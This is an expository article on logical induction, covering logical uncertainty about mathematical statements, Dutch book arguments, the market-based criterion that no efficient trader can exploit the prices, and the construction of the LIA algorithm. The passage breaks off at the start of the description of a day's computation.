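# Logical induction: probabilities for mathematical statements, how they converge, and why the early ones can be uninformative

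## Uncertainty about mathematics, and why standard probability excludes it

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published it in 2016. The theory treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no trader with a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profit from those prices at limited risk. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which describes uncertainty about coins and weather well but does not allow uncertainty about arithmetic. Statisticians and philosophers have known about this gap since at least 1950.

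### Coins and digits of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces uncertainty about mathematics with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, thinking will not help, and she has to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, she already has every fact that bears on the answer but has not done the calculation.

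Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, which more computation could remove without any new observation. Mathematicians work with it constantly and sometimes quantify it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Assigning probabilities to conjectures is harder. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional spaces. According to Morgan, experts had no shared view of whether it was true until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. After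 that, most of them believed it, although Thurston's work did not bear directly on the original claim. Similarly, Garrabrant and his co-authors report that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they felt inclined to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture but had no principled way to say by how much.

### Theories, proofs and undecidable sentences

To state the problem exactly, we need an exact definition of "follows from". A formal theory consists of a formal language and a set of axioms in that language. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers whose axioms describe addition and multiplication and permit proof by induction. A sentence is a statement in the formal language. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones by modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A"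 and "if A then B". This one rule is enough because Garrabrant and colleagues count the axioms of logic among the axioms of the theory. The last line of a proof is a theorem, and a theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can list theorems of PA for as long as it runs, but a particular theorem may come very late in the list.

"The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" translates into a sentence of PA about a finite calculation, and PA either proves or refutes it because the steps of the calculation can be written out as a proof. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is free of contradictions, it cannot prove the sentence expressing that fact. If PA proves nothing false, it cannot refute that sentence either. A sentence that the theory in use neither proves nor refutes is called undecidable, and computing more consequences of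 PA will never settle it.

### Coherence, and the argument from 1+1=2

Let P assign to every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability given all the logical relations between sentences. For PA this comes to three requirements:

- every theorem has probability 1;
- every sentence that PA refutes has probability 0;
- if PA proves that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then the probability of "φ or ψ" is P(φ) + P(ψ).

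It follows that sentences which PA proves equivalent have equal probabilities, and that if PA proves "if φ then ψ", then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). The inequality holds because P(ψ) is the sum of the probabilities of two exclusive cases, "ψ and φ" and "ψ and not φ". PA proves that the first case is equivalent to φ, so its probability is P(φ), and the probability of the second is at least 0.

That inequality prevents a coherent reasoner from being uncertain about a digit of π. Garrabrant and his co-authors, who trace the recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, illustrate it with the 87,653rd digit. Let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7, and suppose that it is. PA then proves φ, so it also proves "if 1+1=2 then φ", since a provable sentence follows from anything. By the inequality, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ). The left side is 1, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as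 of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, PA refutes φ and P(φ) is 0. Nearly everyone would answer 10% before calculating, but that probability is incoherent in both cases.

Coherence thus presupposes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about some sentences, and Yuan explains which ones using a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of PA are true. By the theorem, the coherent assignments that give those axioms probability 1 are exactly the ones obtained by drawing a model at random and letting P(φ) be the chance that φ is true in it. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others. The sentence stating that PA is consistent is one example, so a coherent reasoner can give it probability 0.8. But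 every theorem of PA is true in all the models, including the theorems that give the digits of π, so the reasoner must be certain of every digit. Standard probability therefore allows uncertainty only about sentences that computation within PA can never settle.

Weakening the axiom that demands certainty only partly solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the axiom, covering all necessary truths, all logical truths, or only tautologies, which are sentences true purely because of how "and", "or", "not" and "if" work. The weakest version does not require certainty about a digit of π, which is not a tautology, but it still requires omniscience about tautologies. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to classify Peirce's Law, "if (if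 (if p then q) then p) then p", which is a tautology. Surely she is not irrational for being less than certain of it when she starts the table, or for growing surer with each of the four rows. *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) adds that the boundary is in an odd place. The weakest version demands certainty about even enormously complex tautologies, but not about the obvious "for all x, if x is F then x is F", because the truth of that sentence depends on the word "all".

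### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for coherence is a betting argument due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a probability as a price, so a reasoner who gives φ probability 0.6 will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner at her own prices, that together lose her money however things turn out.

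Suppose she prices "the 87,653rd digit is even" and "the digit is odd" at 60 cents each. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1.00, so she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. If she had priced them at 40 cents each, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for 80 cents and collected a dollar. She is protected only if the two prices add up to a dollar. In general, prices expose their owner to a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

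Suppose she corrects this by charging 50 cents for each ticket. These prices seem sensible, and they are safe against a bookmaker as ignorant as she is. But a bookmaker who has done the calculation and found, say, that the digit is odd can buy the "odd" ticket for 50 cents, collect a dollar, and do the same with as many tickets as she will sell. If the bet were on a coin, we would call this inside information and not fault her, because the coin could have landed the other way and her loss was not guaranteed. But the digit is odd in every logically possible world, so her loss is guaranteed in the same sense as the earlier loss of 20 cents. Eells stresses that the bookmaker needs no more factual knowledge than she has, because logical and mathematical skill is enough.

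A reasoner with finite time always has infinitely many theorems left to prove. If she sells a ticket that pays a dollar if one of them is true, and prices it below a dollar, a bookmaker who has proved the theorem can buy the ticket for a certain profit. By the usual standard, anyone exposed to a sure loss in this way is irrational, and that includes everyone who is unsure of a theorem. Pettigrew notes that James Joyce's accuracy argument reaches the same conclusion without bets. On that argument, degrees of belief are irrational if some alternative set would be closer to the truth in every possible world. Someone who is 50% confident in a provable sentence would be closer to the truth at 51% in every logically possible world.

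### Weaker standards

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) opens with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. As Eells sets it out, Hacking's remedy is to restate the axioms in terms of what a person knows. A sentence is "personally possible" for someone who does not know it to be false. The axioms then require certainty only for sentences she knows to be true, and require probabilities to add only where she knows that two sentences exclude each other. A person can know p, know "if p then q", and know that modus ponens is valid, yet not know q because she has never put them together. Hacking changes the betting argument to match, admitting only bookmakers who know no more than the person they bet against.

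Eells thinks it is too lenient to limit the bookmaker to what the bettor knows. The bettor would then count as rational as long as she had not noticed her own incoherence, so reflecting less would make her less likely to count as irrational. He would prefer to require rational people to recognize simple logical facts but not complex ones, or to treat rationality as a matter of degree that depends on how complex a logical fact the person can recognize. Either approach needs a measure of complexity, which he does not construct.

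Some think that standard probability never needed repair. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) recommended the new theory to anyone who had wondered how a Bayesian could be comfortable betting on Goldbach's conjecture. In the comments, the physicist Matt Leifer called logical omniscience a pseudo-problem. On his reading, the Dutch book argument requires people to avoid only bets that they believe are sure losses, and a mathematician who bets on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't believe that her bet is one. Leifer accepts that the usual rules of probability then bind a person only where she believes that the logical relations behind them hold. Eells's complaint against Hacking seems to me to apply unchanged to Leifer's view.

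Hacking and Leifer both permit a reasoner who has not calculated a digit of π to give 10% to a particular value for it, but they equally permit her to give 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that every proposal that only suspends the laws of probability until somebody finds the relevant proof leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Their own weaker condition still allows bookmakers who know more than the reasoner, but limits how fast those bookmakers can compute. This is similar to Eells's line by complexity, except that the limit applies to the bookmakers.

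### What a solution should do

Nobody has an agreed test for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, so writers on the subject have tended to list properties that a good reasoner ought to have. Garrabrant and his co-authors collected seventeen such demands from the literature. These matter most for what follows:

- The method should be computable. This already excludes at least one otherwise attractive proposal, by Marcus Hutter and colleagues in 2013, which no computation can even approximate.
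- The probabilities should be coherent in the limit, so that the beliefs the reasoner would reach with unlimited time obey all the laws above.
- They should be roughly coherent before then. If a program can output only one number on input 7, a reasoner who has noticed this should not be sure both that the output is 0 and that it is 1, even while the program is still running.
- Where the reasoner knows nothing more specific, probabilities should follow frequencies, which gives about 10% for a far digit of π.
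- The reasoner should be calibrated: of the things to which she gives 30%, about 30% should turn out true.
- She should be undogmatic, and not stay fixed at 0 or 1 on a sentence without a proof or a refutation.
- She should be hard to exploit, in the sense that nobody can run a Dutch book against her in practice.

The 2016 algorithm is designed to meet two of these directly, computability and resistance to exploitation, and "Logical Induction" proves that formal versions of the others follow. The paper's main reason for thinking the algorithm captures part of good reasoning about logic is that so many properties follow from one betting condition. The algorithm leaves some demands on the longer list unmet, partly because no method can meet all seventeen at once. It does not run efficiently, and it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. The paper also acknowledges that the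 properties it proves hold only in the limit or after an unspecified time, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and it calls the result theoretically interesting but impractical.

The main dispute is over how serious that concession is. Garrabrant and his colleagues defend the market criterion as the right way to weaken the Dutch book argument. A sceptic can reply that a user only ever sees the probabilities from a finite number of days, and that a guarantee about what happens eventually may not constrain those at all. Pettigrew instead develops Hacking's idea and keeps the Bayesian framework. In his account, a reasoner starts with a set of worlds that includes logically impossible ones, and learning a theorem rules some of them out, much as seeing the coin rules out the worlds where it landed the other way.

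## The logical induction criterion: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

### Bookmakers with limited time

The classical Dutch book argument implies that anyone unsure of a theorem is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument, but they count a losing set of bets against a reasoner only if someone could find it with a feasible amount of computation. Suppose she prices tickets that pay $1 on a remote digit of π at 10 cents for each value, and the digit would take centuries to calculate. Some bet would certainly cost her money, but no bookmaker can work out which one to place. If she prices both "even" and "odd" at 60 cents, a bookmaker only has to add two numbers to see the profit, and she could have added them herself. On this view, only the 60-cent prices are a failure of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues took some inspiration from Scott Aaronson, who had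 argued in 2013 that an account of logical uncertainty must involve computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

Traders with limited time can still find many kinds of error in the prices. Suppose a fast program can generate a family of sentences that all turn out to be true. If the prices do not reflect this pattern, a trader can use it to make money repeatedly. Prices that no fast trader can exploit must therefore come to reflect every pattern of this kind. "Logical Induction" gives this as its main informal reason for thinking that such prices amount to good reasoning.

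In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's five authors, applied the same argument to analogies between different areas of mathematics. If a fast program can write out two lists of sentences whose truth values usually match, the prices will come to match too. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written out as paired lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and gave a more general version of the argument. If mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for guessing well before they have a proof, then presumably a fast algorithm could use it to trade, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians. This argument covers only hunches that can be turned into explicit bets on particular sentences.

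### The deductive process

The reasoner learns from a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day. The list on day n, written D_n, keeps every earlier sentence and may add new ones. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Only finitely many strings are that short, so each day's list is finite. Every theorem has a proof, so it eventually appears, but a theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters doesn't appear until day one million. The reasoner must give sensible probabilities to sentences in the meantime.

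### Plausible worlds

A share in φ pays 1 dollar if φ is true. To value a trader's shares before anyone knows whether φ is true, the definition considers every outcome that the published theorems have not yet excluded. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it meets two conditions:

- it respects "and", "or" and "not", so that "φ and ψ" is true in it exactly when φ and ψ both are, and so on;
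- it makes every sentence in D_n true.

The first condition is called propositional consistency, and it is much weaker than consistency with arithmetic. It treats a simple equation, or a sentence that begins with "there is an x such that", as a unit with no internal structure, so a newly published theorem amounts only to something like "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both even and odd can therefore stay plausible for a long time, even though it contradicts arithmetic. It becomes implausible only when the published list contains sentences that exclude it by "and", "or" and "not" alone.

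Garrabrant and colleagues use this weak condition because a limited reasoner can check it. Given a finite list of sentences, a computer can try every combination of true and false for their parts and see which ones fit, but a limited reasoner cannot tell in general whether a world agrees with everything that PA implies. A stricter condition would also bring back logical omniscience, because if only worlds consistent with PA counted, a correct bet on a digit of π would count as won before anyone had calculated the digit. The weaker condition leaves the same worlds in the end, since once the deductive process has published all the theorems of PA, only worlds consistent with PA remain.

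### Prices and traders

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, is the cost in dollars of one share of φ on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. She has to write her beliefs down because the theory separates what she already knows from what she could work out. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but for a much longer sum of ones they have to count the ones to find out whether it is even.

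A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. For each day it supplies a list of sentences and, for each sentence, a formula that computes a number of shares (positive to buy, negative to sell) from the prices so far. The reasoner has to accept every order at her listed price. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it spends a net 60 cents on a portfolio whose value depends on whether φ and ψ are true.

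A trader can make money without any information about whether a sentence is true. One of the paper's examples compares φ with "not not φ", which has the same truth value as φ in every plausible world. If φ is cheaper by 10 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". Whether φ is true or false, the two holdings cancel out and the trader keeps one cent. The trade shrinks to zero as the gap between the prices closes.

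That gradual shrinking illustrates a general rule that the amounts a trader buys and sells must vary continuously with the prices. A trader cannot buy φ whenever it costs less than 60 cents and sell it whenever it costs more. Oscar Cunningham, commenting under Yuan's post, explains that it has to move gradually from buying to selling across some small interval around 60 cents. This is necessary because the reasoner will set her prices by looking at what the traders would do, and a trader that jumped from buying to selling might leave her no price at which it neither buys nor sells.

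A trader is efficiently computable if it can compute its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. It can use those steps to look for patterns or to rerun the deductive process and find what has already been proved. In the standard example, rerunning the process by brute force means checking every string of up to n characters, and the number of such strings grows exponentially with n. A trader that relies on brute force can therefore reach only the theorems from much earlier days.

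### Exploitation

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares, where a share counts as 1 dollar if its sentence is true in that world and as nothing otherwise. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. Buying s shares of φ on day i then changes the trader's net worth in W by

s × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

and its net worth on day n is the sum of these amounts over all its trades up to that day. (Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares.)

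A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, but its possible gains have no upper limit.

In the simplest example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share every day. This strategy ignores prices, so it is continuous, and it takes almost no computation. Suppose the deductive process first publishes "1+1=2" on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader loses 50 cents a day, for a total of $49.50 by day 99. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader's hundred shares are worth $100 and cost $50, so it is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day. Its losses never exceeded $49.50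 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. The same holds if the proof appears on some later day t, because the possible loss is always less than 50 cents times t.

Now suppose the trader spends its 50 cents a day on the sentence stating that PA is consistent. If PA proves nothing false, the deductive process never settles this sentence, so worlds in which it is false stay plausible forever. In those worlds the trader has lost $500 after 1,000 days and keeps losing money. Its possible losses are unlimited, as are its possible gains, so it does not exploit the market.

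A trader can fail in the same way even if every sentence it buys is a theorem. Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on are all theorems, the market prices φ_n at 50 cents on day n, and the deductive process publishes φ_n only on day 2^n. A trader that buys a share of φ_n on every day n eventually collects on all of them. But by day 1,000 the process has published only the first nine, and the other 991 shares may all be worthless in some plausible world. In that world the trader is down $491, and its loss keeps growing. To exploit this market, a trader has to be patient. It can buy one share and wait until that sentence is published before buying the next, so that it never risks more than 50 cents and gains 50 cents each time. Even if it buys again on the same day each sentence is published, its first five purchases fall on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. It still exploits the market, because its profit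 grows without limit and the definition sets no time limit.

### Profit on sentences that never pay out

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a person behind the market who must buy and sell at the listed prices and pay a dollar on each share once the deductive process publishes its sentence. For "1+1=2", she receives 50 cents a day and eventually pays out a dollar a day. But this picture leaves out traders who profit from sentences the process never settles.

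Let φ and ψ be two undecidable sentences such that PA proves "φ or ψ". For example, φ could say that PA has no proof of 0=1, and ψ could say that PA has a proof of 0=2. If PA proves 0=1, it also proves 0=2, so at least one of φ and ψ must be true, and PA can prove this. Suppose that a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for a total of $5.

| World | Value of the 20 shares | Net worth |
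|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ false | $10 | +$5 |
| φ false, ψ true | $10 | +$5 |
| both true | $20 | +$15 |
| both false | $0 | −$5 |

Before the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", all four rows are plausible and the trader could lose its $5. Publication removes the row in which both are false, leaving the trader at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the prices don't change, the trader can exploit the market by making the same purchase every day, even though neither φ nor ψ ever appears on the list and no share ever pays out.

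These prices are wrong because they add up to only 50 cents. When at least one of two sentences must be true, the laws of probability require their probabilities to add up to at least 1. The criterion therefore pushes prices toward obeying those laws, even for sentences that can never be proved or disproved.

A reasoner can't avoid exploitation by declining to guess, either. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a simple policy that is eventually right about every theorem: price each sentence at 0 until the deductive process publishes it, and at 1 from then on. Under this policy, the price of the sentence stating that PA is consistent stays at 0 forever, so a trader can buy one share a day without risk. On day n it owns n shares, worth n dollars in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation because the trader's losses must be bounded in every plausible world,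 but its gains need to grow without limit only in some of them.

### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor over that process. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that a program could use a logical inductor to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before it has found a proof either way.

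"Logical inductor" describes a property that many different sequences of prices can have. The property is hard to check directly, because one has to show that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. In slides comparing the theory with standard probability theory, Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's four coauthors, listed the axioms for probability theory and put a row of question marks in the corresponding place for logical uncertainty.

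### Why the criterion allows some profit

Requiring that no trader make any sure profit, as the classical argument does, would again require logical omniscience, which no computable procedure can achieve for PA. Suppose that a share of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents on day 1. One trader buys a single share that day, another sells a single share, and neither ever trades again. Both strategies are trivial to compute, and one of them is certain to profit unless the price is already the correct one, 0 or 1.

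These two traders win once and stop. The criterion permits this because a trader that profits from a finite number of mistakes has only a finite total gain. It excludes mistakes that a single efficient strategy can profit from without limit. The criterion sets no maximum on finite gains, so a trader may make a million dollars from bad early prices as long as its net worth doesn't keep growing without limit.

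The limit on risk is just as necessary. Suppose the digits of π are unpredictable and the market prices "even" at 50 cents for each one, which is as good a price as anyone could give. A trader can bet on "even" every time and double its stake after each loss. Each win recovers all the losses in that run and adds a profit equal to the original stake, so the trader's profits grow without limit. But its debts can also become arbitrarily large during a long losing run. If the criterion ignored debts, this trader would count as exploiting the market, even though the market's prices were sound.

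### Why polynomial time

Computer scientists often use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible computation, but the theory does not depend on it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls the choice "not crucial to the definition". It uses polynomial time because polynomial-time procedures are easy to combine. Many proofs in the theory construct a trader that reconstructs all of its earlier strategies before deciding what to do today. If each strategy takes about n² steps to write out, then n of them take about n³. This would break a rule allowing only n² steps, but n³ is still a polynomial, so the new trader is efficient and the proof works.

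A different limit on the traders' running time gives a different theory of the same form. If traders may use only n² steps, the prices have to resist fewer strategies. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such inductors as "dumber" but quicker to run. One could also restrict the traders to linear time and set prices by the same method, but the prices would lose some of their good properties. Critch's slides state more generally that an algorithm can satisfy a fairly arbitrary set of conditions against exploitation.

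Polynomial time also only loosely matches the informal argument about bookmakers who could find the bets in practice. A trader that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although no real computer could run it for long. A trader may also have any finite list of facts built in. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on this in their proofs, where a trader can contain the number of the day on which it should start trading, even if nobody can discover that number. The criterion therefore protects the reasoner against many strategies that no actual bookmaker could find. This is more than the informal argument requires, and it makes it less obvious that any computable reasoner could satisfy the criterion.

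### The existence theorem

The central theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process. Every theory whose axioms a computer can list, including PA and the standard axioms of set theory, therefore has a computable logical inductor. The sentences do not have to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the basic facts could be the bits of a webcam image, in which case the prices would come to predict the video.

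The proof combines all the efficient traders into one large trader and uses continuity to find prices at which that trader has practically nothing to gain. The large trader is computable but, as Cunningham notes in the discussion under Yuan's post, not efficiently computable. So under the theorem a computer can calculate each day's prices in finite time, but the reasoner is not held to the polynomial time limit that applies to the traders.

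## The algorithm that computes the prices

To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm called LIA and show that no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Each day, LIA has to choose prices at which the traders' orders earn almost nothing, but those orders depend on the prices. LIA can solve this problem because every trader supplies a formula in advance, from which LIA can calculate what the trader would buy or sell at any prices. It tries different prices until it finds suitable ones.

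LIA has three subroutines. MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm uses Budgeter to merge all the efficient traders into one. Each day, LIA runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm.

### Prices for one trader

Suppose a trader deals in only one sentence, φ, and the number of shares it would buy today varies continuously with the price. If it would buy at a price of 1 dollar, MarketMaker can set the price at 1 dollar, and the trader pays a dollar each for shares that can never be worth more than that. If it would sell at a price of 0, MarketMaker can set the price at 0, and the trader receives nothing for shares on which it may owe a dollar each. Otherwise, the trader would not sell at 0 or buy at 1. Since its demand is continuous, it must be zero at some price from 0 to 1, and at that price the trader does nothing. So there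 is always a price at which the trader gains nothing, whether φ is true or false.

With several sentences, the demand for one can depend on the prices of the others, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. If the trader's formulas cover m sentences, a list of m prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that every continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Garrabrant and his co-authors apply it to a rule for adjusting prices:

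new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices,

with any result above 1 replaced by 1 and any result below 0 replaced by 0. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, as they acknowledge, but it gives the right fixed point. Suppose the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged. If the trader buys φ at those prices, the rule would push the price of φ up, so the price must already be 1. If the trader sells φ, the price must already be 0. The trader's gain on s shares of φ in a world W is s × (W(φ) − P(φ)), and this is now zero or negative for every sentence and every world.

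Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but does not give a way to compute them, as the earlier example of φ and "not not φ" shows. Let their prices be p and q. The trader buys q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ". The rule changes p to p + (q − p) = q and q to q + (p − q) = p, so it swaps the two prices. Its fixed points are the infinitely many pairs of equal prices, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Applying it repeatedly need not lead to one, because prices of 20 and 60 cents would swap forever.

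MarketMaker never uses the deductive process. It limits the trader's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including contradictory ones in which φ and "not φ" are both true. It therefore needs no information about arithmetic or logic, and whatever the prices come to reflect about either must come from the traders and their budgets. Critch lists this among the surprises in his slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues. A gambler that balances its bets well doesn't need the laws of probability built in, because it will learn to imitate the rules by which its bets are settled.

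### Why the formulas must be continuous

MarketMaker would fail against a trader that bought one share of φ when the price was below 50 cents and sold one share otherwise. At any price, the trader would gain at least 50 cents in one of the two cases, either when φ is true or when it is false.

If the rules allowed a trader to buy whenever a sentence's price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no market could satisfy the criterion. This trader would lose about half the time on an ordinary sentence, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A theory such as PA can express χ because the prices are computed and PA can describe computations. If χ costs less than 50 cents, it is true and the trader has bought it. If it costs 50 cents or more, it is false and the trader has sold it. The trader wins either way, and it can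 win again every day with a new sentence of the same kind.

The rules instead require a gradual change, so such a trader's demand passes through zero near 50 cents, and MarketMaker can set the price there. Garrabrant and his co-authors interpret the requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can see the prices. They mention other designs that might also work, such as hiding the prices and letting traders draw random truth values for a sentence, with the sentence's price as the probability of drawing "true".

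The definition guarantees continuity by letting traders build their formulas only from prices up to and including today's, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. If the prices are fractions, a computer can calculate the exact value of any such formula.

### Finding the prices by search

The prices at a fixed point can be irrational. For example, a trader that demands 0.5 − p² shares of φ at price p stops buying when the price reaches 1/√2, or about 0.7071. MarketMaker therefore accepts approximate prices, which allow the trader to gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n. This limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10.

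This small allowance lets a search succeed. The trader's gain in any world varies continuously with the prices, and only the truth values of the m sentences in its order matter, so there are at most 2^m cases to consider. At the fixed point the gain is zero or less in every case, so it stays below 2^(−n) in every case throughout a small region around that point. Every such region contains a list of prices that are all rational numbers. MarketMaker goes through all finite lists of rational prices in a fixed order. For each list it evaluates the trader's formulas, computes the gain in each of the 2^m cases, and stops at the first list that keeps every gain below 2^(−n). Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search ends, though the computation doesn't use the theorem.

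MarketMaker prices every sentence outside the trader's order at 0, so each day's list of nonzero prices is finite. It limits the trader's gains to 1/2 dollar on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, which adds up to less than 1 dollar over any number of days. The trader therefore cannot exploit these prices, whatever the deductive process publishes.

### Budgets

MarketMaker could handle all the efficient traders at once if they were combined into a single trader, but adding up their orders would not work. Suppose one trader places bets that would exploit the market, and another always places the opposite bets. Their orders cancel at any prices, so the second trader's unlimited losses would offset the first trader's unlimited gains, and MarketMaker could output prices that the first trader can exploit.

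Budgeter prevents this. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, and produces a version of the trader whose net worth never falls below −b in any world that is plausible at the time. It keeps a record of the net worth the original trader would have had in each world. If that record reached −b or lower on an earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter cancels today's order and all later ones. Otherwise it multiplies today's order by the smallest value, over all worlds plausible today, of

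1 / max(1, L / (b + N)),

where N is the trader's net worth in that world before today and L is what today's order would lose there. The sum b + N is the money the trader has left in that world. If L is no larger than this in any plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through in full.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $2 and is down $1.50 in the worlds where φ is false. It orders two shares of φ at 50 cents each. The order would lose $1 in those worlds, but only 50 cents of the budget is left, so Budgeter halves the order to one share. The next day, the original trader's record, counting the full order, is −$2.50, and Budgeter stops it. A trader therefore trades normally until the first day on which it could lose its whole budget, and never trades after that day.

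The computation is finite because only the sentences in the trader's orders and in the published list matter. The factor for today's order depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet chosen, so Budgeter supplies the factor as a formula. That formula uses only the permitted operations, so the altered trader is still continuous.

Budgeter stops a trader once it could have lost its whole budget in some plausible world, even if its bets turn out to be correct. For example, the earlier trader buys one share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents each day, and the process publishes the sentence on day 100. With a budget of $10, the trader could have lost everything by day 20, so Budgeter stops it. With a budget of $49, it lasts until day 98. With $50 or more, Budgeter never stops it, because its possible loss peaks at $49.50.

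By definition, a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its possible losses. Any budget above that limit leaves its trades unchanged, so at least one budgeted version of the trader also exploits the market. Nobody knows in advance how large that budget has to be.

### The trading firm

TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders, so it first needs a list of them. No procedure can decide in general whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard trick and list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. To get a trader's strategy for day n, the firm runs the program on n and stops it after the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the firm uses it. Otherwise the trader makes no trades that day. Every pair gives an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list.

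The firm then makes a copy of each trader for every budget of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and adds up the results. The copies of trader 1 have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. In general, the weights of trader k's copies add up to 2^(−k).

The sum has infinitely many terms, but two facts let the firm reduce it to finitely many. First, trader k places no orders before day k, so only the first n traders matter on day n. Second, the firm can compute a limit each day on how much any of these traders could have lost so far, whatever the prices. A trader's copies with budgets above that limit all place the same orders as the original, so the firm can replace them with a single copy that has their combined weight.

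The weights also limit what the firm can lose. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm's total loss is at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

Standard ensemble methods combine the forecasts of many programs and give more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and his co-authors stress that traders in the firm, by contrast, do not have to predict anything, as the trader in φ and "not not φ" shows. Also unlike in ensemble methods, the weight of a copy never rises. A successful trader gains influence only if its own strategy places larger orders as it wins, which Budgeter allows because winnings add to the money the trader has left.

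### A day's work and the correctness proof

On day n, LIA does the following:

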